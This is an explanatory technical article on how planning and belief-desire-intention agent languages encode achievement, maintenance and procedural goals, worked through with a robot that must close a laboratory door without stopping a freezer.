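# Achievement, maintenance and procedural goals: how formal agent languages encode directives

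## Directives, states, actions and goals: the background

A person can give a robot at least three different orders about an open door. "Get the door closed" describes a state of the world without specifying how to reach it. "Keep the door closed" requires the same state to hold from now on. "Close the door by clearing the path, pushing the door shut and writing the log" lists actions. Computer scientists who design languages for autonomous agents (programs that sense their surroundings and choose actions without a person directing each step) call the state to reach an achievement goal, the state to preserve a maintenance goal, and the list of actions a procedural goal.

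All three orders are directives, meaning orders, requests or instructions, whatever their wording. "Could you get the door?" is also a directive, although grammatically it is a question. "Imperative" is a narrower term for a sentence in the form of a command, such as "Close the door". People who hear that sentence rarely ask whether the speaker cares about the door being closed or about the act of closing it. A programmer has to decide, because the program will contain either the state or the action.

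Two lines of research provide ways to write the decision down. In automated planning, a program starts with a description of the current situation, the desired situation and the available actions, and searches for actions that lead from the current situation to the desired one. In belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming, a program keeps explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted. Both use the same few concepts, which a small example can introduce.

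### The laboratory door

The model of the robot's laboratory consists of five yes/no features: whether the door is open, whether the door is locked, whether something blocks the robot's path to the door, whether the freezer is on, and whether the log has its entry. A state is one complete set of answers. At the start, the door is open and unlocked, the path is blocked, the freezer is on, and the log is empty.

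An action is a step the robot can take. Its preconditions are the features a state must have before the robot can take it, and its effects are the features that change as a result. All other features stay the same.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the path | path blocked | path clear |
| Push the door shut | door open, path clear | door closed |
| Cut the power | freezer on | freezer off; door closed, if it was open |
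| Lock the door | door closed, door unlocked | door locked |
| Write the log | log empty | log written |

Cutting the power closes the door because electricity holds it open. It also stops the freezer, which runs on the same supply. The table has no action for restarting the freezer or unlocking the door, so stopping the freezer and locking the door can't be undone.

Five yes/no features allow 32 combinations. Eight of them are impossible because an open door cannot be locked. Another four (door closed, path blocked, freezer on) cannot be reached, because the robot has to clear the path before it can push and has to stop the freezer if it uses the power. That leaves 20 states, few enough to check any claim about the example by hand.

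In the starting state, the robot can clear the path, cut the power or write the log, but it cannot push until the path is clear. It can close the door in two actions by clearing the path and then pushing, which leaves the freezer running, or in one action by cutting the power, which stops the freezer.

Staff in the building may open the door at any time unless it is locked, and the robot cannot control when they do. Computer scientists call such an environment non-deterministic because the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. According to *Planning in BDI Agents*, a survey of how planning algorithms combine with agent reasoning, virtually all interpreters for BDI languages assume non-deterministic change and full observability (the agent can see the whole current state).

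A plan is a course of action that exists before anyone carries it out. A run, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions that results. Because of the staff, the same plan can lead to different runs. Suppose the robot follows the plan "clear the path, push the door shut, write the log". In one run, it ends up beside a closed door with the log complete. In another, a technician walks through the door while the robot is writing, and the run ends with the log complete but the door open. The robot made no mistake in the second run, since every action had the effect that the table gives for it.

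### Eventually, always, until

Stating a goal precisely requires a way to describe runs. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, time here is linear (it does not branch into possible futures) and discrete (every moment that has a successor has an immediate one).

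Encodings of directives rely mainly on three operators. The diamond, ◇φ, means "eventually φ", so the condition φ holds now or in some later state. The box, □φ, means "always φ", so φ holds now and in every later state. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) glosses the pair as "in some future moment" and "at all future moments". The third operator, φ U ψ, means "φ until ψ". On the standard definition, ψ must come true at some point, and φ must hold in every state before that point but need not hold afterwards.

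To express goals about actions, van Riemsdijk and colleagues add an expression done(a), which holds in a state if the agent has just executed action a to reach it.

Two runs show how these differ. In the first, the robot clears the path, pushes the door shut and writes the log. In the second, it cuts the power and writes the log. Staff leave the door alone in both, and nothing changes after the last action.

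| Formula | Plain reading | Run with the push | Run with the power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇ closed | the door is closed at some point | true | true |
| □ freezer on | the freezer is on throughout | true | false |
| freezer on U log written | the freezer stays on until the log has its entry | true | false |
| ◇ done(push) | at some point the robot has just pushed the door shut | true | false |
| □ closed | the door is closed throughout | false | false |

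The first row is the same for both runs. The last row is false everywhere because the door is open in s₀ and "always" includes the present. So an order to keep the door closed, given while it is open, must mean something other than □closed. One candidate from van Riemsdijk and colleagues is □(¬closed → ◇closed), which means that whenever the door is not closed, it is closed again later. This formula is true of both runs.

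### Beliefs, desires and intentions

BDI programming takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires and are needed to explain rational action. Van Riemsdijk (2006), in *Cognitive Agent Programming*, illustrates the difference between desires and intentions with a shopping trip. Someone who merely desires to go shopping after work may come home and watch television instead, whereas someone who intends to go will normally go. Once people have formed an intention, they do not reconsider it unless a significant problem arises, and they do not adopt new intentions that conflict with it.

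In a program these attitudes become data structures. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about its environment and itself. Goals describe what the agent is to bring about. Intentions are commitments to particular goals, and in practice they consist of the plans the agent is partway through. These plans come from a plan library, a set of recipes that a programmer has written in advance. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Collier and colleagues, 2020) explains that a recipe typically has a trigger (the event that makes it relevant), a context (what the agent must believe for the recipe to be applicable) and a body of actions and subgoals. A recipe for the door might have the new goal "door closed" as its trigger, "path blocked" as its context, and "clear the path, push the door shut" as its body. A second recipe might have the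 same trigger but the context "path clear", and its body would contain only the push.

The interpreter that runs such a program repeats a cycle, which *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) divides into four steps. The interpreter collects new events, such as a new goal or a change picked up by the sensors. It then updates the beliefs, selects plans from the library in response to the events, and executes one step of one intention. Since the agent returns to its sensors after every step, it can notice the technician at the door before the plan is over.

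"The agent believes that the door is closed" means only that its belief store contains or implies that entry, which may be false. When Dennis and colleagues verify agent programs, they therefore prove that the agent never chooses what it believes to be bad, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. This guarantee covers the agent's decisions but not their external effects. With a faulty door sensor, the robot could choose an action it believes to be harmless and still cause harm. Every goal condition that the robot tests is likewise a condition on its beliefs.

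Plan libraries are a convention of the field, but an agent can also build a new plan by searching over all the actions available to it, which researchers call planning from first principles. Some systems combine the two. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) still describes plans fixed in advance as the rule in most BDI systems, although researchers now propose dozens of frameworks a year that use machine-learning models in some part of the design.

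### Kinds of goal

By 2008 each agent language had its own list of goal types, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues proposed a taxonomy to organize them. It first divides goals into two kinds. Action-based, or procedural, goals are about carrying out actions, and the concrete type in this category is the perform goal. State-based, or declarative, goals describe how things should be without specifying how to bring that about.

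State-based goals divide further by how many states they refer to. An achievement goal refers to a single state, the one in which the condition comes true, and its formula is ◇φ. A query goal, the goal of having a piece of information, also refers to a single state. A robot that has to find out whether a door is locked reaches this goal once it believes that the door is locked or believes that it is not. A maintenance goal refers to many states, and its simplest form is □φ. A perform goal for an action a is written as ◇done(a).

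Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish procedural goals from plans because a procedural goal can be less specific than any plan, though some of the literature treats the two as the same. "Either push the door or cut the power" is a goal about actions, and so is "if you ever cut the power, write the log afterwards". A robot cannot execute either goal line by line. It needs a concrete plan to fulfil them, just as it does for a goal about states.

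On their account, each type of goal picks out some runs of a system as better than others. They first define a goal as a mental attitude that represents "preferred progressions" of a system, where a progression includes both the states and the steps between them. The definition therefore covers goals about the state of a door as well as goals about pushing. A goal is fulfilled if the actual run is among the preferred ones.

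They then found the definition too weak. A robot that merely waits for a draught to blow the door shut may prefer progressions in which the door closes, but it does nothing to bring them about. So they redefined a goal as a set of preferred progressions that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. This addition separates goals from the specifications used in software verification. A specification may contain the same formula, ◇closed, but engineers use it to judge a program's behaviour from outside, while the program itself uses a goal to decide what to do.

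A programmer could leave out explicit goals and write plans that happen to produce the right runs. In the door example, though, once the technician has walked through and the plan has finished, a robot with only the plan has no record of what the plan was for, and so no reason to go back. If "door closed" is stored as a goal, the robot can compare the goal with its beliefs and try again. Bordini and colleagues describe a similar gap in the way BDI programmers handle reactions. A robot that drives to its charger when the battery runs low is in effect keeping the charge above some threshold, but in the usual style of programming that purpose exists only in the designer's mind, and the code contains just the trigger and the response.

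Researchers do not use the taxonomy's terms consistently. De Silva and colleagues apply "achievement goal" to both branches and distinguish procedural goals "to do" from declarative goals "to be". They class Jadex, a widely used BDI system built on Java, as procedural, but van Riemsdijk, in her thesis, describes its goals as behaving declaratively.

The disagreement is partly over what "declarative" should mean, and the thesis distinguishes four senses of increasing strength. In the weakest, the goal describes a desired state, though it may still work as the name of a procedure when the program runs. In the second, the description also governs what the agent does, especially when it may drop the goal. The third requires the language to enforce this behaviour, so that it does not depend on how carefully the programmer writes the plans. The strongest applies only to agents that reason logically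 with their goals and can derive, for instance, the goal "door closed" from the goal "door closed and log written". Jadex goals are declarative in the first three senses but not the fourth.

### One construct for every type

Besides a definition of a goal, a programmer needs to know what an agent does with one. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use a single construct, g(C, E, S, π), which they can adjust to produce each type of goal in the taxonomy. C and E are sets of rules, each pairing a condition on the agent's beliefs with an instruction to activate, suspend or drop the goal. S is the goal's current status, either active or suspended. π is the plan the agent is using for the goal, and may be empty.

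A goal's life cycle begins when the agent adopts it, and a directive can prompt that adoption. Van Riemsdijk's thesis describes an extension of AgentSpeak(L), an early and very compact BDI language, in which one agent's request adds a goal to another agent's pending events, provided the requester has power over the receiver. In the 2008 construct, a newly adopted goal starts out suspended with an empty plan, since the agent may be busy with something else.

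When the condition of an activate rule holds, the goal becomes active. Only then does the agent produce a plan for it and start executing the plan step by step. A suspend rule can return the goal to waiting, and the agent keeps the unfinished plan so that it can later resume where it left off. A drop rule permanently removes an active goal and the rest of its plan. A suspended goal has to become active before the agent can drop it.

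Before each planning or acting step, the agent checks whether any suspend or drop condition holds, and it continues only if none does. If a plan finishes and no such condition holds, the agent makes another plan. If a plan's next action is impossible, the agent discards the plan but keeps the goal. The agent therefore keeps trying by default, and the drop rules determine how committed it is. Achievement, maintenance and perform goals differ only in the conditions the programmer puts into C and E.

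The agent has two sets of rules because a condition can call for different treatment during a plan than at its end. The agent tests C while the plan is non-empty and E when it is empty, either because the plan has finished or because the agent has not made one yet.

Suppose a robot has the plan "clear the path, push the door shut, write the log" and the rule "if the door is closed, drop the goal". If the rule is in C, the robot drops the goal right after pushing the door shut, and the log stays empty. If the rule is only in E, the robot finishes the log before checking the door. If a technician has opened the door by then, the condition fails and the robot makes a new plan.

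Putting the rule in C alone causes a different problem. If the plan ends with the push, the plan is empty by the time the door is closed, so the robot no longer consults C. The rule can't take effect until the robot has produced another plan for a door that is already closed. A programmer who wants the robot to stop as soon as the door is closed, whenever that happens, has to put the rule in both sets.

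Some conditions make sense only in E. The clearest example is the belief that the plan has run to completion, which is false while the plan is still running. A newly adopted goal has an empty plan, so the rule that first activates it must also be in E.

In the construct's formal rules, a function takes the goal and the agent's beliefs and returns a non-empty plan. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the function looks the plan up in a library or searches for one from first principles, but they assume that it avoids plans that interfere with the agent's other active goals. If the robot's only goal is a closed door, there are no other goals to interfere with, so "cut the power" is as acceptable as "clear the path, push the door shut".

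## A directive as a state to reach

The main argument for giving a robot only the state to reach, and leaving it to work out the actions, is that the robot is better placed to discover the conditions around it. A technician who says "get the door closed" may not know that something is blocking the robot's path, or that a colleague is about to walk through. Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification* illustrates the argument with a cash machine. If the machine has several ways of paying a customer, its specification should contain the intention to pay and leave the choice of ways to the implementer. A machine with a record of what the customer wants can also offer a smaller sum when it cannot pay the full amount.

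A stored goal also lets the robot try again when it has finished its plan and the door is still open. Khan (2007) points out in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals* that the goal also helps when outside interference makes the plan impossible but leaves another way to close the door. And the robot can stop early if somebody else shuts the door.

### Planning problems and their solutions

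Automated planning depends on this encoding. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a program of the same name that planned for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program takes a model of the present situation (a set of logical formulas), a set of operators and a goal formula. Each operator has a precondition, a list of formulas to add to the model and a list to delete from it. For instance, "push the door shut" has the precondition "door open and path clear", deletes "door open" and adds "door closed". The program solves the problem when it produces a model from which it can prove the goal formula.

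An earlier technical note, *STRIPS* by Nilsson and Fikes (1970), translates the order "push a box to place b" into the formula ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), or "something is a box and is at b". The formula leaves out the verb "push", so a robot can satisfy it by carrying a box to b or, if a box is already there, by doing nothing.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) follows the same pattern. Researchers created it in 1998 so that the planners in a competition could all read the same problems. A PDDL problem file lists the initial facts and a goal formula, so "get the door closed" would become something like `(:goal (door-closed))`.

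In mathematical terms, a classical planning problem consists of a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of goal states S⋆ ⊆ S, a set of actions A, and a transition function γ. The value γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and it exists only if the preconditions of a hold in s. A solution, or plan, is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ such that

- each action is executable when its turn comes, so that s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on all exist;
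- the last state, sₙ, is in S⋆.

*Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) uses the same notion of a solution, and adds that for most real applications nobody can list all the states. A planner therefore works with variables that describe the states, such as the five yes/no features of the laboratory.

For "get the door closed", S⋆ contains every state in which the door is closed. "Clear the path, push the door shut" is a solution, and so are "cut the power" and longer sequences such as "write the log, cut the power". Whether a sequence is a solution depends only on whether its final state is in S⋆, so the definition gives a planner no reason to prefer one solution to another.

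STRIPS's search method doesn't supply any grounds either. The program first tries to prove the goal formula from the current model. If the door is already closed, the proof succeeds and no action is needed. Otherwise, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the situation and the goal, and looks for operators whose effects would let the proof continue. Pushing and cutting the power both add "door closed", so both are relevant. Pushing requires a clear path, so STRIPS makes that precondition a subgoal and finds the operator "clear the path". Cutting the power requires only that the freezer be running, which it already is.

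Fikes and Nilsson mention three of the factors that decide which branch STRIPS explores next: the number of goals remaining, the number and types of predicates in them, and the complexity of the difference. All three measure how much work the search has left, and none depends on what else an operator would change.

To rank solutions, a programmer has to add costs. In *Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger (2025) distinguish satisficing planning, in which the planner may return any plan, from optimal planning, in which it must return a plan with the lowest total cost. Which plan is optimal therefore depends on the costs the programmer assigns. A common default is 1 per action. Cutting the power then costs 1, while clearing the path and pushing costs 2, so an optimal planner cuts the power, which stops the freezer. If the programmer raises the cost of cutting the power to 10, the planner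 returns the plan that clears the path and pushes. Even a high cost does not forbid an action, however. If the obstacle were too heavy for the robot to move, cutting the power would be the only way to close the door, and the planner would return that plan at any finite cost.

STRIPS also solves its problem before the robot moves to close the door. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an operator, which the program applies to its model while planning, from the action routine that moves the robot. The function γ gives a single result for each action, so it can't account for staff who open doors. A classical planning problem defines which plans are acceptable, but not how long the robot should keep trying if the plan fails or when it may give up.

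### Persistent goals and intentions

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque examined when an agent may drop a goal. They offered their answer both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. In their model, a possible world is a complete course of events. The agent's chosen worlds are among those compatible with everything it believes, and the agent has p as a goal if p is true in every chosen world.

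An agent has a *persistent goal* that p if it meets three conditions:

1. It has the goal that p be true at some later time.
2. It believes that p is false now.
3. It will not drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

The first condition applies the formula ◇p to the chosen worlds. Under the second, a robot that believes the door is closed cannot have a persistent goal of closing it. The third makes the goal persist because only two beliefs can release the agent, and the belief that the task has become tedious or expensive is not one of them. This condition also refers to the future, so, as Khan notes, nobody can tell whether an agent has a persistent goal until the agent drops it.

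Cohen and Levesque acknowledge that such an agent is fanatical, so they add a *relativized* persistent goal, which the agent may also drop if it learns that a further condition q has become false. The condition can be another agent's intention. If q is "the technician wants the door closed", the robot may stop once it learns that she has changed her mind. An encoding of directives needs a condition like this because a person who gives an order can normally withdraw it.

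Cohen and Levesque then define intention as a special kind of persistent goal, with separate definitions for actions and states. On Khan's account, an agent intends an *action* if it has the persistent goal of performing the action immediately after believing that it is about to perform it. The belief requirement excludes actions performed unknowingly, so a robot that backs into the door and happens to shut it has not carried out an intention to push the door shut.

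An agent intends a *state* p if it has the persistent goal of performing some sequence of actions e after which p is true. Two conditions apply to the moment just before e:

- The agent believes that it is about to perform some sequence of actions, possibly different from e, after which p will be true.
- The agent does not have the goal that e should fail to result in p. Put positively, in at least one of its chosen worlds it performs e and p follows.

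The belief condition allows an agent to intend a result without knowing the exact steps in advance. The robot may expect to clear the path and then push, but if it finds that somebody has already moved the obstacle, it only needs to push.

The condition about chosen worlds rules out accidental success. Suppose the robot is dragging the obstacle aside when the obstacle snags a cable, which cuts the power and makes the door swing shut. The robot's actions closed the door, and the robot believed it was about to close the door. But if it closed the door by snagging a cable in none of its chosen worlds, it did not close the door in the way it intended.

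This clause separates accidents from intended results. It does not limit which intended means are acceptable, and a robot that decides to cut the power and then does so can meet every condition in the definition.

The definition also requires more than the technician wants. If she shuts the door herself, the state she wanted has come about, but the robot has not performed any actions that produced it. The persistent goal is therefore a better match for "get the door closed" than the full intention.

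### Three degrees of commitment

In Cohen and Levesque's model, every chosen world is one the agent believes possible. Anything the agent thinks is bound to happen is therefore true in every chosen world and counts as one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, regard this as overcommitment and build a different model. Their worlds are trees, with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. A condition is *inevitable* if it is true on every branch from the present moment, and *optional* if it is true on at least one. They treat intention as a basic attitude and do not define it in terms of goals.

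Their model also treats side effects differently. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that fillings always hurt without having pain as a goal or an intention. Cohen and Levesque aim for a similar result, in which agents need not intend all the side effects they foresee. So a robot can cut the power to close the door, foresee that the freezer will stop, and not intend to stop it. This is plausible as a description of intention, but it doesn't protect the contents of the freezer, because a robot can leave a side effect out of its intentions without trying to avoid it.

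Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, which differ in how long an agent must keep an intention. In each, the agent starts by intending φ to come true eventually on every branch, written INTEND(inevitable ◇φ). BEL and GOAL stand for the agent's beliefs and goals.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | What can release the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | it believes that the door is closed |
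| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | it also learns of a broken hinge and no longer believes that the door can close |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | it believes that the door is closed, or it gives up the goal because the technician withdraws the order |

The broken hinge also releases an open-minded robot from its commitment, because Rao and Georgeff require agents to believe that their goals are possible. They also allow mixed strategies, so an agent may be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It can then change its goals but will not reconsider a method once it has chosen one. Of the three basic strategies, only the open-minded one fits orders that people can withdraw, since a single-minded robot would keep trying to close a door that nobody wants closed any more.

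From these definitions Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has achieved what it intends. "Until" is weaker in their logic than in ordinary temporal logic, since it allows the agent to keep the intention forever, but a separate axiom requires every intention to end eventually. A blindly committed agent can give up an intention only once it believes φ, so it must eventually believe φ.

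This proof does not require that the robot be able to close the door. With the broken hinge, it implies that the robot will eventually believe, falsely, that the door is closed. To rule out false beliefs, Rao and Georgeff add an axiom of true beliefs, BEL(φ) → φ, and call agents that satisfy it competent. Under the same conditions, competent agents actually achieve what they intend. Rao and Georgeff concede that real agents often cannot satisfy this axiom, and that their results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

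Singh makes this weakness his main objection to earlier theories of intention. He argues that they assume agents succeed before dropping their intentions, without asking whether the agent knows how to succeed or acts on the intention at all. Rao and Georgeff have a partial answer in a further theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intentional actions and retains its beliefs about their results. They describe these conditions as reasonable in a world free of surprises, but a laboratory with staff walking in and out is not such a world. The commitment axioms are more useful as rules for when an agent may stop than as guarantees that it will succeed.

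### The GOAL language

A logic of this kind describes agents from outside. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues noticed in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that these logics treated goals as states to bring about, whereas agent programming languages of the time, such as AgentSpeak, stored structures built from actions. They designed a language called GOAL to close this gap.

A GOAL agent keeps two databases, a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, and writes the formulas in both in the same logical language. The beliefs must be consistent. Every formula γ in the goal base has to meet three conditions:

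1. The agent's beliefs do not entail γ.
2. γ is not a contradiction.
3. Any formula that γ entails is in the goal base too, as long as it meets the first two conditions.

A program can test both databases. The test Bφ is true if and only if Σ entails φ. The test Gψ is true if and only if ψ is a member of Γ.

De Boer and colleagues illustrate the language with an agent that buys books online when its user tells it to. In the sample program, the goal base begins with one formula, that the agent has bought both *The Intentional Stance* and *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason*. The third condition makes each purchase a separate goal, so a rule about buying a single book can apply. When the agent believes it has bought one book, it drops that goal but keeps the goal of having bought both.

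More oddly, the same condition makes "door closed or freezer off" a goal whenever "door closed" is a goal and the robot believes neither half, a pattern philosophers know from Ross's paradox. This does little harm as long as "door closed" stays in the goal base as a separate goal, because turning the freezer off would achieve only the weaker goal.

An agent can have two goals without having the goal of achieving both at once. For example, it may have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema, but not the goal of being in both places at the same time. It may even have goals that contradict each other, since it can achieve them one after the other. A programmer encoding an order can therefore choose between two separate goals, "door closed" and "log written", which can come true at different times, and the single goal "door closed and log written", which requires a state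 in which both are true.

GOAL agents do not store plans. The programmer writes rules that pair a test on beliefs and goals with an action:

- B(path blocked) ∧ G(door closed) → do(clear the path)
- B(path clear) ∧ G(door closed) → do(push the door shut)

The goal test in each rule shows what the action is good for. De Boer and colleagues also assume that the agent considers every rule again and again, so it cannot neglect the push forever. With only these two rules, the robot never cuts the power, even though its goal only describes a state. An agent that searches over all its actions can use any of them to reach its goal, whereas a GOAL programmer has already limited the options by writing the rules. De Boer and colleagues say that the bookshop agent more or less follows a fixed recipe.

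By default, a GOAL agent is blindly committed and drops a goal exactly when it believes the goal has been achieved. The programmer can override this with the action drop(φ), which removes every goal that entails φ. If the goal is "door closed and log written" and the technician withdraws the part about the door, drop(door closed) removes the combined goal but leaves "log written" in place. The action adopt(φ) adds φ as a goal but is unavailable if the agent already believes φ.

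### Success and failure conditions

The general construct g(C, E, S, π) of van Riemsdijk and colleagues covers this kind of goal too. They write an achievement goal as A(s, f), where the success condition s describes the state to reach and the failure condition f describes circumstances in which the agent should assume that s is out of reach. In full, the definition is:

A(s, f) = g({⟨s ∨ f, drop⟩}, {⟨s ∨ f, drop⟩, ⟨true, activate⟩})

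The drop rule is in both C (checked during a plan) and E (checked between plans), so the agent gives up the goal as soon as it believes s or f. The rule with the condition "true" activates a newly adopted goal without further conditions.

For "get the door closed", the success condition s is "door closed". The failure condition f determines when the robot gives up. If f is always false, the robot stops only when it succeeds, as in blind commitment. If f is "the door cannot close", the robot also stops when the goal is impossible, as in single-minded commitment. If f also includes "the technician has withdrawn the order", the robot can drop the goal when the technician changes their mind, as with a relativized goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the choice of f to the programmer. Some languages also attach a set of procedures to s and f.

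In a variant, A′(s, f), the drop rule is missing from C:

A′(s, f) = g({}, {⟨s ∨ f, drop⟩, ⟨true, activate⟩})

The robot now finishes its current plan even if it comes to believe partway through that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. So if the plan ends with writing the log, the robot writes it under A′ but not under A.

That difference exists only if the robot shuts the door itself. Suppose a technician shuts the door while the robot is still clearing the path. Under A′ the robot carries on with its plan, but it cannot push a door that is already shut, so it discards the plan. It then finds that s is true and drops the goal with the log still empty. If the log matters, the programmer should make it part of s.

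The robot tests s and f against its beliefs, so a mistaken belief can make either test wrongly pass or wrongly fail. If a faulty sensor reports an open door as closed, the robot drops the goal of closing it, and the door stays open. If the sensor later recovers, the robot will believe that the door is open but will no longer have the goal of closing it. Repeating the order while the sensor is still wrong does not help. Under A(s, f), the robot adopts the goal and drops it immediately after activation, while in GOAL it cannot adopt the goal at all.

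If the sensor reports a closed door as open, the robot tries to push the door, fails, discards the plan and makes another. The next plan may be to cut the power, which would stop the freezer even though the door was closed all along. A false belief in f is less harmful, because the robot only gives up on a door it could have closed.

The way actions are defined can also make the robot's beliefs wrong. In the formal semantics of GOAL, an action is an update to the agent's beliefs. After the push, the robot believes whatever the programmer's description of pushing implies, so it drops the goal even if the real door has bounced open again. De Boer and colleagues also include among their examples of basic actions ins(φ), which inserts φ directly into the belief base. If a rule answered the goal "door closed" with ins(door closed), the robot would drop the goal without touching the door. No sensible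 programmer would write that rule, but the definition of success allows it. Ruling it out takes a requirement that is not part of the goal, namely that the robot's beliefs about the door be based on the door itself.

Even with perfect sensors, A(s, f) covers only the moment the door closes. The robot clears the path, pushes the door shut, detects that it is closed and drops the goal. If a technician opens the door a minute later, the run still satisfies ◇closed, and the robot no longer has a goal that would make it go back and close the door.

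## A directive as a condition to maintain

An order to keep the door closed requires a goal that persists while the door is closed, whereas an achievement goal ends once the door is closed. The technician could repeat "get the door closed" every time she finds it open, but then she would have to monitor the door herself, and the robot would only close it when told.

*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) presents a logic that describes what groups of BDI agents can bring about with the plans they have. In its basic version, an agent permanently drops a goal once it has satisfied it. Yadav and Sardina make a small change to handle maintenance goals, restoring the goal whenever its condition fails.

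Programs with maintenance goals that come back after a violation are also easier to verify. Yadav and Sardina's checking algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula for these programs, while for programs with achievement goals its running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents and goals. An agent drops an achievement goal once it has met it, so the algorithm has to keep track of every combination of open and finished goals. This isn't necessary for maintenance goals, because whether the agent needs to act on one depends only on the present state.

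### Repairing the condition after it fails

A maintenance goal is reactive if the agent waits for a violation and then repairs it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues obtain one from their general construct with two rules:

M(φ) = g({}, {⟨φ, suspend⟩, ⟨¬φ, activate⟩})

Both rules are in E, the set that the robot tests between plans. The belief that the door is closed would end an achievement goal, but here it only suspends the goal, and neither set contains a drop rule.

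Suppose the robot receives M(door closed) in the starting state, with the door open and the path blocked. The goal becomes active, and the robot clears the path and pushes the door shut. Its plan is now empty and it believes that the door is closed, so it suspends the goal. When a technician walks through and leaves the door open, the goal becomes active again. The path is already clear, so one push is enough. The robot repeats this cycle for as long as it runs.

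Keeping the goal also makes the robot less vulnerable to a sensor that reports an open door as closed. Under M(door closed), the robot only suspends the goal and resumes work once the sensor recovers. The opposite error, reporting a closed door as open, is as harmful as it is with an achievement goal.

### "Always, if open, then eventually closed"

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues pair M(φ) with the formula □(¬φ → ◇φ). This simplifies to □◇φ, which is much weaker than what the technician wants, although the original formula sounds close to it.

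Take any state in a run that satisfies the formula. If the door is closed in that state, then ◇closed is true there, because "eventually" includes the present. If the door is open, the formula itself guarantees ◇closed. So ◇closed is true in every state of the run, which is what □◇closed means. The converse is immediate, since a condition that holds in every state holds in particular in those where the door is open. Hence

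□(¬φ → ◇φ) ≡ □◇φ

"Always, if not φ then eventually φ" is equivalent to "always eventually φ". An infinite run satisfies it if and only if φ is true infinitely often, with gaps of any length. For example, if φ means that a door is closed, and the door is closed only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it has been closed in just six states after a million steps. The run still satisfies the formula because the door will always be closed again at some later step.

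No finite record of the robot's behaviour can prove that it has broken such a goal, either, because the door might still close later, no matter how long it has been open. By contrast, a single open state is enough to prove that the robot has broken □closed.

An agent running M(φ) acts sooner than the formula requires. Its rules make it start a repair as soon as it believes the door is open and has no unfinished plan for the goal. A proof that a robot satisfies □◇closed does not establish any limit on how long the door stays open, and a planner given only the formula could delay the repair.

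### Maintainability

A deadline, such as "whenever the door is open, it is closed again within two steps", is an obvious remedy, but the robot can miss it through no fault of its own because it shares the door with the staff. If a technician pulls the door open each time the robot pushes it, the robot misses every deadline.

Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, deal with this problem by separating the agent's own actions from those that come from outside. They start from stability, a concept from the theory of discrete event systems (systems that change through separate events). Roughly, a system is stable if every possible run keeps returning to the desired states, whatever the environment does. This amounts to requiring □◇φ of all runs. They argue that this is too strong as a maintenance goal for reactive and software agents, and give examples of agents that are not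 stable but meet a weaker condition, which they call maintainability. They also give algorithms that check whether a system is maintainable and generate a way of controlling it.

The laboratory example shows why the stronger requirement is unreasonable. In one possible run, the technician defeats every push and the door is never closed. The system is therefore not stable, even though the robot does everything it can.

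In 2008 the same three researchers, together with Thomas Eiter, stated the weaker requirement with a bound. The agent must be able to restore the condition within k steps from any state that may arise, provided that nothing outside interferes in the meantime. In the laboratory k is 2, because the robot never needs to do more than clear the path and push the door. A bound of 1 is too low. From the starting state, the robot can close the door in one step only by cutting the power. If a technician then opens the door while the path is still blocked, closing it again takes two steps.

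Unlike □◇closed, this requirement can be violated within a finite time. If the staff leave the door alone for two steps and it is still open, the robot has violated the requirement. But the robot doesn't have to get the door closed when disturbances come too fast. In a busy corridor where people never leave the door alone for two steps, it may be open all day without violating the requirement.

### Acting before the condition fails

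Restoring a condition after it fails doesn't help if the failure can't be reversed. Suppose the robot has the maintenance goal M(freezer on) and the achievement goal "door closed". The freezer is running, so M(freezer on) is suspended. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume that the planner avoids interfering with the plans of active goals, but M(freezer on) is not active and its plan is empty, so the planner has nothing to protect. The robot may therefore cut the power while pursuing "door closed". M(freezer on) becomes active only after the freezer stops, and the robot has no action that restarts it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a condition true can mean refraining from some actions, and that this takes more advanced reasoning than their rules can easily represent.

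An agent with a proactive maintenance goal predicts violations and acts to prevent them. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah contrast this approach with purely reactive repair in *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (2006) and develop it further in *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (2014). They define a maintenance goal as including two further goals, one for repair and one for prevention. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues write a maintenance goal as maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F) in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (2010).

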